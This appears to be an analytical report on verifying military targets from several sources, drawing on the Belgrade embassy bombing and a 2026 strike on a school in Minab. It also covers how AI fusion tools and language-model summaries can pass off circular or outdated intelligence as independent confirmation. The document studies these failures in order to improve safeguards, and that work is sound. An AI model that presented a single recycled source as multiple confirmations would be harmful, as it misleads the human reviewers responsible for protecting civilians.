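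These phrases do not correspond to an agreed percentage, so they can be misunderstood. Under American intelligence standards, an analyst may call something "likely" when its probability is only 55 per cent. A commander who hears that a building is "likely" a weapons store may assume the evidence is much stronger than that.

Another view is that the required certainty should rise with the harm that a mistake would cause. Voss describes commanders as already considering urgency and the probable harm to their own forces or to civilians if they are wrong. A simple model makes the idea precise. Let p be the probability that the target is military, B the benefit of destroying it if it is, and H the harm of destroying it if it is not. The expected benefit, p × B, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p) × H, only when

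p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the harm from a mistaken strike equals the benefit of a correct one, the attacker needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the target is military. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for a possible school, the threshold is 90 per cent.

Under the model, if the civilian harm would be only a quarter of the military benefit, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and an army could destroy an empty house that was probably civilian. The law does not permit this, so a threshold that rises with civilian harm needs a fixed minimum. In practice, nobody can measure military benefit and civilian harm on one scale.

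Until July 2023, the Pentagon's manual rejected a legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, partly on the ground that it would probably put civilians at greater risk. The revised manual requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, as quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The manual calls this presumption the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. No later revision of the passage has been found.

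The change was clearest for buildings. Lawfare cites an earlier handbook from the US Army's legal school, which stated that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. The 2023 revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, with examples. But the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" in intense wars.

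Critics think the presumption puts the burden on the wrong side. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) repeats an older argument that the defender controls a building and knows its use, while the attacker has to find out. That is true, and defenders who misuse civilian buildings deserve blame. But the people inside a school cannot correct a foreign military's database, and Article 57 already makes the attacker responsible for verifying the target.

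The American presumption may also be too easy to rebut, because even an outdated entry that labels a school as a naval building is information that "indicates" a military objective. The school's protection then depends on whether the duty to verify requires officers to check the entry first.

### Does the law already require independent confirmation?

One argument holds that existing law already demands a second source for many fixed targets, without any new rule:

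1. An attacker must carry out all feasible checks.
2. For a fixed site, checking a second independent source is often feasible.
3. A machine's recommendation adds no check if it rests on the same record as the original nomination.
4. The law therefore already requires independent confirmation in such cases.

The word "everything" in Article 57 supports the opening premise. But there is always one more check to make, and the ICTY committee left commanders some discretion over their resources. Wolf argues that a check is no longer required when its military disadvantage outweighs its benefit to civilians.

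An invented example shows where that point might lie. An analyst has 1,000 site records, of which 20 are wrong. Comparing a record with a recent image takes 15 minutes and exposes 80 per cent of errors. Checking every record takes 250 hours and prevents 16 mistaken attacks, or about 16 hours for each attack prevented. If 15 of the 20 errors are in the 100 oldest records, checking only those takes 25 hours and prevents 12 attacks, or about two hours each. Few commanders could claim that two hours of an analyst's time is too much to spend on sparing a civilian building. After a full check, however, only four errors remain, and a second full check would take at least 60 hours for each error it caught. The duty therefore covers every check that is worth the time it takes, and checks on old records are likely to come first.

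The claim about fixed sites is strongest for a building whose use is visible from outside, because the building does not move and planners may have had years to photograph it. Völkerrechtsblog cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from open sources alone, which suggests that the military could have done so too. But the journalists knew which building to examine, while the military had thousands of targets to check. Clouds can also hide a site, and an image of a data centre or telephone exchange may not show how it is currently used.

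These difficulties limit the premise but do not defeat it. Planners can spread the work over peacetime, and the committee's demand for an effective intelligence system implies they should prepare before the first strike. Even in a fast campaign, some checks remain feasible because strikes on many fixed targets can wait a day.

The value of a machine's recommendation depends on what the software examined. The reviews before the Belgrade strike show the problem with rechecking the same data. If a database wrongly labels a school as a barracks, and the software relies on that label to propose an attack, its agreement with the database is not evidence that the label is right. Software can still catch other errors in a record, such as coordinates that do not match the street address, and it may add evidence by analysing a new image. Maven draws on many data sources, but that alone does not show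 that any of them was used to check the label on a particular building. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that a recommendation cannot confirm a fact if its only evidence for that fact is the record being checked.

With these corrections, the conclusion holds in fewer cases. If an attacker relies on an old record to target a building, and could check that record against another source with little military disadvantage but does not, the attacker has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The other source must be independent at least in the sense that it did not copy the first, because a copy would not be a serious check of accuracy.

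The law does not, however, require a particular number of sources. Article 57 sets a standard of care and, according to Völkerrechtsblog and Voss, prescribes no fixed set of measures. One clear video of soldiers loading rockets in a yard on the morning of a strike may be enough to show the yard's military use. Several sources may not be enough if none of them could have revealed a mistake. Before a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, a partner force assured the Americans that there were no civilians in the area, and none were visible to American troops on the ground or in drone video. The strike killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the account.

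The Belgrade case is the most awkward precedent for the argument. Reviewers had relied on circular checks of a fixed building, yet the committee recommended no investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target and that another agency had misinformed senior leaders. But the committee was considering criminal responsibility, which required intention or recklessness, and it worked largely from public documents. It called the review mechanisms a failure and did not find that they had satisfied the duty to verify.

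## When two sources are independent

The officers who reviewed the Belgrade target consulted maps, databases and satellite images, and none of these showed that the building was an embassy. Adding sources helps only if they do not all contain the same error. Two sources are independent if their errors do not come from a common origin, so that one can be right where the other is wrong. To apply that definition, a reviewer has to trace each piece of information to its origin.

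### One observation, many entries

Suppose that two years ago a satellite photographed naval tankers at the fuel depot in the port town. An analyst described the photograph in a report. A colleague used the report to create a database entry, "naval fuel storage". Another analyst read the entry and judged that the depot supplied the fleet. A reviewer now has a photograph, a report, a database entry and an expert's judgement that agree, but the last three all depend on the photograph.

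Each step can introduce its own mistakes. A sensor, such as a camera or radio receiver, records one place at one time, and its record may be blurred or incomplete. The writer of a report interprets that record and may mistake a bus for a tanker. A database entry often reduces the report to a label, without the date or the writer's doubts. An analyst's judgement can add knowledge, for example about how the enemy navy moves its fuel, but it adds no evidence if the analyst has only read the entry.

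*JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication, distinguishes a source from a discipline. A source is a line of reporting, such as an agent or an intercepted radio channel. A discipline is a method of collection, such as human or signals intelligence. Having several sources or disciplines does not establish that their reports are independent. Two agents may have heard the same rumour from one dock worker. A photograph and an intercepted call come from different disciplines, but an enemy could fake the evidence in both by parking empty tankers at a depot and broadcasting false fuel orders. The ministry warns that deception planners now expect analysts to compare sources, and so plan to deceive several at once.

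Circular reporting occurs when several assessments repeat material from one source and the repetition looks like corroboration. It can happen without anyone being careless. For example, one agency sends an ally a summary containing a claim, the ally repeats the claim in its own assessment, and the first agency reads that assessment and becomes more confident in the claim.

Secrecy makes it harder to notice when two reports share a source. The ministry recommends blending material from many sources into one picture, partly because this "disguises the source" and may allow more people to read the result. That protects agents and gets information to the units that need it, but readers of two blended reports can't tell whether the same agent is behind both.

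One source often leads analysts to another, as when they photograph a place because an intercepted signal came from it. The photograph is still independent evidence, because the camera records whatever is there. The image analyst's interpretation is less independent if someone has told the analyst to expect a naval depot.

### What a source's grade leaves out

Intelligence staff have long graded how far they trust a report. NATO's system, often called the Admiralty Code, uses a letter for the reliability of the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the grader cannot judge. An improbable claim from a usually reliable agent would be B5, and a confirmed claim from an unreliable one would be E1.

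The UK Ministry of Defence tells staff to judge a source's reliability and a claim's credibility separately, because a reliable agent can make an honest mistake or fall under enemy control, and an unreliable one is sometimes right. People find this difficult. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research in which graders mostly chose matching grades for the two, such as A1, B2 and C3. This suggests that their opinion of the source influenced their opinion of the claim, or the reverse.

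Circular reporting can make the number wrong. Suppose a grader gives a report about the depot a 3, for "possibly true". If an ally then repeats the claim without naming its source, the grader may take this for confirmation and change the 3 to a 1. The ministry tells staff to watch for circular reporting, but the grade doesn't show which source confirmed the claim or where that source got it, and it has no date. Staff are supposed to review grades as new intelligence arrives, so a site that nobody is watching can keep a high grade for years.

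### The Belgrade embassy

The bombing of the Chinese embassy on 7 May 1999 is an unusually well-documented case of checks that shared an error. Most of the detail comes from American officials, who had an interest in showing that the strike was an accident. Many people in China believed it was deliberate. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which a senior US diplomat presented in Beijing that June, found no evidence that it was.

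The intended target was the Yugoslav procurement agency at 2 Bulevar Umetnosti. The error began when an intelligence officer tried to find that address on a map using the addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile away. The officer wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way along parallel streets, and so arrived at the location of the embassy, about 300 metres from the agency.

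Staff then checked whether any protected sites were nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave the old location. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director's testimony to Congress, puts that location about four miles away. The no-strike list should have caught the mistake, but the US State Department explained that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", so both contained the same outdated address. The circular check of the coordinates could catch a typing error, but it could not show that staff had picked the wrong building.

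The satellite images did have a separate origin, but they didn't reveal the mistake either. They showed an office building with no visible flag or seal. An independent source is useful only if it could reveal the particular mistake, and satellite images seldom show who works in a building.

Better sources existed. American officials had visited the new embassy, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report had given it correctly. But nobody had put the address into the databases or consulted the people who knew it.

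The officer whose late warning never reached senior managers did have independent information. The officer learned of the nomination by chance and remembered reading years earlier that the agency was a block away from the chosen building. Three days before the strike, the officer phoned the task force in Naples and that evening found information supporting these doubts, but left for a training course without passing it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer found that the building was on that night's target list and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Tenet says staff in Europe understood the officer to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

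The target folder did not explain how the officer had found the location, so the reviewers had little reason to doubt it. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers would have questioned the location if they had known the method. He suggested describing the method in the folder and requiring more certainty for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries.

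Hamre also pointed out that this was the only such misidentification among more than 900 targets. That good record contributed to the failure because, according to the State Department, the earlier successes had made everyone confident in the procedure. The government's main correction was to keep its databases more up to date, which reduces mistakes but leaves every check dependent on the same records. A promise to ask other governments where their buildings were did more to make the checks independent, because an embassy's staff know its address without consulting an American database.

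### When independent sources are out of date

Suppose that in the same month two years ago, a satellite photographed naval tankers at the depot and a radio operator separately intercepted an order for naval fuel. Both reports were right at the time, but the depot switched to supplying buses last year, so both are now wrong. Tracing the reports' origins would not reveal this change, so verification must require sources to be current as well as independent. Being current is not enough on its own, because two reports written this morning may describe the same drone video.

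The recent evidence must also concern the fact in doubt. A photograph from last week may confirm that the depot's storage tanks are still standing without showing whose fuel is in them. In that case, the evidence for naval use is still two years old. If the photograph shows buses at the pumps, a reviewer should not dismiss it just because the two older sources indicate naval use.

### How much a second check adds

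A simple formula shows how much protection is lost when checks share errors. Let p be the probability that a check misses a wrong entry, and suppose two checks have the same p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss with probability p × p. If their misses have correlation r, then

probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The correlation r is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks always miss the same entries. The added term is the covariance, which measures how much the two misses occur together. It equals r times p(1 − p), the variance of each check.

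In an invented example, a military has 1,000 nominations, of which 20 are wrong, and each check misses 10 per cent of wrong entries.

| Checks | Chance that a wrong entry passes | Wrong targets passed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2 |
| Two independent checks (r = 0) | 1% | 0.2 |
| Two checks, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| Two checks, r = 1 | 10% | 2 |

With two independent checks, an average of one wrong target would get through in every five batches of this size. With a correlation of 0.5, an average of more than one would get through in each batch. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the chance of a joint miss, from 1 to 1.9 per cent.

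Outdated observations alone can give two sources' misses a correlation of 1. Suppose two of the 20 wrong entries became wrong after both sources last observed the sites, and both sources reveal the other 18 errors. Each check then misses the same two entries, or 10 per cent, even though neither source copied the other.

Nobody can calculate r for a single building. A military could estimate it for two kinds of check by testing them on entries it knows to be wrong. If each check misses 20 of 200 such entries, independent checks should have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation r is 0.5. For an individual target, the practical substitute is to find out whether the two sources share an origin and when each observation was made.

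Requiring confirmation also delays attacks on valid targets. Suppose each source independently fails to confirm 10 per cent of the 980 valid nominations, perhaps because of cloud or a lack of intercepted calls. Both sources confirm only 81 per cent of them:

980 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 186 valid targets rejected

One source would reject 98 valid targets. Adding the second therefore prevents 1.8 more wrong attacks and rejects 88 more valid targets, or about 49 for each wrong attack prevented. Most of those rejections matter little if the targets are fixed sites and the attacks can wait.

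A second source that copies the first adds neither this cost nor the benefit. If both sources always fail to confirm the same valid targets, requiring both rejects only the 98 that one source alone would have rejected. So if a confirmation rule hardly ever delays anyone, inspectors should check whether the sources are independent.

A third independent source can reduce the cost. If any two of three must confirm the target, and each has the same 10 per cent error rates, the chance that at least two fail is

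3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

On average, 0.56 wrong targets would pass and about 27 valid ones would be rejected. Both figures are lower than with one source, and far fewer valid targets are rejected than when both of two sources must confirm. But this requires three independent sources for each target, which may not exist for a data centre or a telephone exchange.

### How AI fusion hides a common origin

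Data fusion software combines information before a reviewer sees it, which can make shared origins harder to notice, most simply when it reports a single confidence score. Suppose a program starts with even odds that the depot is naval, and treats each supporting input as nine times as likely if the depot is naval than if it is not. One input raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. Three independent inputs raise them to 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9), or 99.9 per cent.

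If all three inputs come from one database entry, however, the correct figure is still 90 per cent. The program calculates a one-in-730 chance of error when the actual chance is one in ten. Designers can correct for this overlap only if the program has a record of each input's source.

Language models can cause a similar problem when they summarise reports. Given five reports about the depot, a model might write that "multiple reports confirm naval use", although four of the writers took the claim from the fifth. A careful human reader could make the same mistake if the reports don't name their sources. The summary can also lead to more circular reporting if someone files it in the database, because the next search may return it as a sixth report.

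Two models can also learn the same errors in training. Suppose developers train two image-recognition models on photographs that analysts labelled using the target database. If the database lists every building inside an old naval fence as naval, both models may learn to label such buildings that way. Buying the models from different companies would not help if both companies used the same labels.

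Minab may be a real case of this problem. Just Security warns that if Maven or a similar tool took in the outdated military label without a check, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. This has not been established, and officials have said the error is unlikely to have originated with AI.

### Recording where each input came from

A record of origins would let a reviewer, or the software, count observations instead of documents. The UK Ministry of Defence already expects staff to record where information originated when they group it for analysis. For the depot, such a record might expose how little supports the label on the screen:

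| Item on the screen | Where it came from | Date of observation | What it adds about naval use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry: "naval fuel storage" | Satellite photograph of tankers | Two years ago | The original evidence |
| Intelligence summary | The database entry | Two years ago | Nothing new |
| Allied report | The intelligence summary | Two years ago | Nothing new |
| Language model's assessment: "naval use highly likely" | The three items above | Two years ago | Nothing new |
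| Image model's detection: "fuel tanks" | New satellite photograph | Last week | Nothing; it confirms only that the tanks exist |

The five items in agreement on the screen come from two observations, and only the older observation concerns who uses the depot. A reviewer who saw this table would know to ask someone to examine the vehicles in last week's photograph.

A useful record traces information through every copy and summary. It should identify the original observation, its date, the person or model that interpreted it, and what that interpreter had already seen. If the interpreter was a model, the record should also state where its training labels came from, because two models can examine different photographs and still make the same learned mistake.

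Secrecy need not prevent this. A military could give each observation a coded identifier, so that software could recognise two reports from the same agent without revealing the agent's name. Allies may refuse to share even these identifiers. Their reports may still be valuable, but a reviewer cannot assume that they are independent.

A second model adds information if it examines a new observation, such as a radar image taken through cloud last night. It can also help by interpreting the same photograph differently. If the first model mistakes buses for naval tankers, a model trained on labels from people who had visited the sites might recognise them. But if the photograph is old or shows the wrong building, a second reading will not correct that.

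The test on known errors can also show whether two models make different mistakes, but the correct answers must come from outside the database that supplied the training labels. Otherwise, the test will mark both models correct when they repeat the database's mistakes.

A model can also look for evidence against a nomination in places the analysts have not searched. In Belgrade, software that matched phone-book addresses to buildings might have found the Chinese embassy at the target's coordinates, because the phone book did not depend on the American databases.

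## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. American target data still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about a decade. One American analyst had reportedly noticed the change in 2019. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the failed checks comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

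### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports often call it a girls' school. AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack from interviews, video and satellite images, describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils' parents worked at the base next door, while other pupils were local children. These links did not make the building a lawful target. A UN fact-finding mission found no evidence of military use of the school, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

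The attacks on Iran began at 9.45 am, according to American officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). At about 10 am, school staff started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and about 15 minutes later the government closed schools nationwide. The provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45. In witness accounts collected by Airwars (2026), an injured teacher put the first explosion at about 11.16. Even the later time is less than two hours after the attacks began, which suggests that planners had already chosen the target.

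Most accounts describe two missiles. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first one, staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit that area too. Only a few of those pupils survived. An Iranian education official counted three strikes. AP could not establish how many missiles hit the school itself, but it found from satellite images that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

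AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage. If so, the mistake was in the choice of building, and a more accurate missile would not have prevented it. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding by writing that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", but planners can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school.

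### How many people died

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. AP gives Airwars's full range as 157 to 168 people killed and 95 to 111 injured.

In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. The 156 were 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. In November 2026, Newsweek also gave a total of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

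Some American politicians have used a higher figure of 175, and CNN attributed a count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, to Iranian state media. Early counts were unreliable because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman. The Iranian government used the deaths in its propaganda and kept most foreign journalists out of the country. The Airwars minimum, which differs from the prosecutor's count by one death, is the best supported figure because Airwars researchers checked official names against other sources.

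### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

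In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. An unnamed American official separately told AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding was not shared widely enough among agencies and military staffs.

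The military had known about weaknesses in its records for years. The Modernized Integrated Database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to The Decoder.

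Reviewers looked at the Minab site several times without correcting its entry, and nobody has published what they examined. If each of them reread the same entry, the later reviews could only have made an old classification look more reliable. Unlike in Belgrade, a new photograph could have exposed the mistake, because the pitch and playground were visible from above.

The age of the imagery may not fully explain the strike. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the pitch were already there. Either the planners used older pictures than reported, or somebody had a picture of the school and did not recognise it as one. In the second case, a limit on the age of images would not have been enough, because someone also had to study the image and ask what the building was for.

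Reuters found public evidence of the school as well, in a scan of Iranian business listings that did not depend on the American database. The military had many other sites to check, but at 15 minutes per site, about 21 analysts working one 12-hour shift could have compared old and new images of the roughly 1,000 targets reported for the first day. Some sites would have needed longer, and clouds would have hidden others.

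### Bypassed warnings and missing reviewers

In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases had carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

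If this is right, the commanders had both the authority and a reason to stop. The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets, and analysts could not update all the information before the attack. Warnings on a large share of the records would have done little to help commanders identify which entries were wrong. They could still have kept the flagged sites out of the first wave until someone had examined a recent image. Delay would have had a military disadvantage, because an enemy may empty a base once the war has begun. The public reports do not explain whether commanders weighed that disadvantage for each site or dismissed all the warnings at once.

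The optional vetting by intelligence agencies could also have checked what the building was used for. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip that step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that it was already hard to find people for these jobs in 2017.

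Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm did not examine the site either. Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon had cut such staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and had reduced Central Command's team from ten to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in detail. One specialist reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each. Ten specialists sharing the work would have had just over seven minutes for each, enough to glance at a recent image but not to investigate a doubtful site.

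The cuts also stopped the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating the no-strike list, Wes Bryant told AP. Bryant, who joined the center in 2024 and led its work on assessing harm, is one of the few people to speak about these failures under their own names. He said it was well known inside the Pentagon that the list was out of date.

Staff cuts cannot explain how the error began. The fence went up years before Congress directed the Pentagon to create the center in late 2022, and the school remained misclassified while the office still had its full staff. But the cuts removed people who might have caught the mistake in the days before the war.

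### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics suspected AI immediately, partly because of news reports that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in other operations. On 18 March, Semafor published a different explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the Iran campaign, most of them unnamed, said the base would have been on a target list that Central Command had built up over decades, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They blamed people for missing public information about the school and changes in satellite images.

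Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can search far more information than a team of analysts. That may be true of a system instructed to search the internet or compare new images with old ones, but it does not apply to one that starts from the database's label and never checks it.

Bloomberg's September investigation placed more responsibility on the use of AI. Its sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, said the failures included overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command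 personnel reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates the findings, because AI was only one of the listed causes. But EconoTimes also reports the overreliance, the faster work and the absence of civilian-harm specialists.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats the update as an admission that the software had a gap. The update shows that Palantir considered such a check possible, but not that anyone had asked for one earlier.

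Semafor and Bloomberg both trace the error to a wrong classification of the building that was made before the military used AI on this scale and that people failed to correct. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Earlier American mistakes support this view. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and with the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

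The accounts differ on what happened after the wrong entry reached the planners. Semafor's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had finished, and described how targeting normally works. Bloomberg's sources had seen the internal review, so their account deserves more weight on what Central Command's staff did. It is still second-hand, and everyone involved has interests to protect. Officers may prefer to blame software, while Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data.

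Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they noticed an anomaly, send the site for a detailed comparison of images by computer vision. Bloomberg's sources said some staff expected Maven to point out anomalies. If both descriptions are right, some staff were relying on the software to alert them, but it would compare the images only after a person had noticed an anomaly. Missing an anomaly for this reason would be an error of omission.

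Whether the strike would have happened without Maven is unknown. The base was probably on a target list already, and officers could have approved the same entry on paper. But a slower process might have included fewer sites in the first day's attack or left more time to study each one. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but does not say that Claude suggested the school.

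Better records of how officers used the software would help settle the matter, but they may not exist. In March a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, that person may not have been able to catch the error.

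### An investigation without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment and reached the same conclusion. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. In late June he said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", and in July he accepted that outdated intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The government has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

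A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and in April submitted a report to the command, which then kept it. In the third stage of a damage assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all relevant images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that stage. Three sources told CNN that the omission was abnormal. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years.

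The official's explanation is plausible, given that the database error was about ten years old. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command kept the interviews with people involved in the strike secret from all but a handful of officers, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. Less than a month after the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained what happened.

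*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that members of Congress from both parties were pressing for the results of the Pentagon's investigation. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It judged that the failure to update the database and confirm the target went beyond negligence and was reckless. CNN's account of bypassed warnings, if true, would support the finding that the United States knew of a substantial risk. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

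According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon would hold back its own report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October, and there is no sign that it has published its findings since the elections.

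### Which checks were real

The person who approved the strike probably saw a target that looked valid. That does not make the approval a real check, because the military had the 2019 note and could easily have obtained a recent image. Either could have exposed the error, but nothing in the public record suggests that the approving officer saw them. The table lists each point at which someone could have stopped the strike.

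| Check | Why it did not work | Control or formality? | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's review in 2019 | The analyst noticed the school but recorded it in a tool with no link to the target database | A real check whose result did not reach the target developers | Unnamed officials, reported by AP and The Decoder |
| Later reviews of the site | Reviewers left the military label in place | Apparently a formality, unless they examined evidence that is still secret | News reports; the reviewers' evidence is not public |
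| No-strike list | The list was out of date and probably omitted the school | Not an approval; a search would probably have found nothing | Wes Bryant, by name, on the state of the list; the omission is an inference |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | It was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it | Unknown | An unnamed former official described normal practice |
| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them to save time | The bypass was a real decision; approvals that relied on the old data were formalities | Unnamed sources, reported by Cohen |
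| Civilian-harm review | No specialist examined the site, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one | No check took place | Unnamed officials in Bloomberg's report, summarised by Erfan |
| Maven's recommendation | The system repeated the old classification, and some staff expected it to flag errors | A formality if staff accepted the recommendation without checking the label | Unnamed officials in Bloomberg's report; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
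| Legal review and final approval | Lawyers and commanders probably saw the same military label | Probably a formality | An inference from normal procedure; the Pentagon has not released the approval record |

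## Writing a multi-source verification rule

No public account of Minab mentions a rule that would have automatically stopped the strike because the evidence was old or because every source traced back to the same database entry. American doctrine already contains parts of such a rule, but it lets commanders skip or waive some of the most important parts.

### What military doctrine already requires

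The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set out what a target folder must contain. Analysts have to document every source, and someone else must review the folder before the site becomes a candidate target. The sourcing rules set no minimum number of sources, so a folder that rests on one report can meet them. Each note in the folder carries a "date of last information", which the standards define as the date someone created or revised the note. An analyst who rewords a note today could therefore put today's date on a ten-year-old observation.

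Vetting comes closest to a multi-source check. Four agencies vote on whether the folder describes the target correctly: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Each judges the folder against its own kind of intelligence and abstains if it has none. The standards give the example of a fictional shipping company that smuggles weapons. Two agencies agree with the folder, one abstains, and the NGA agrees but comments that an "Unidentified Area" on a nearly four-year-old graphic is a recreation area. A similar comment about the football pitch at Minab could have exposed the mistake.

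The vetting procedure sets no minimum number of agreeing votes, and commanders may skip vetting, although the standards advise against it. Vetting capacity is also limited. Agencies normally have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours for urgent requests. A session should cover about 20 targets, so a list of 1,000 would take about 50 sessions.

Each command sets its own limit on the age of target information. Once the information passes that limit, the target should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. In peacetime planning, staff have to recheck target graphics only every five years, so a school could open at a site between checks.

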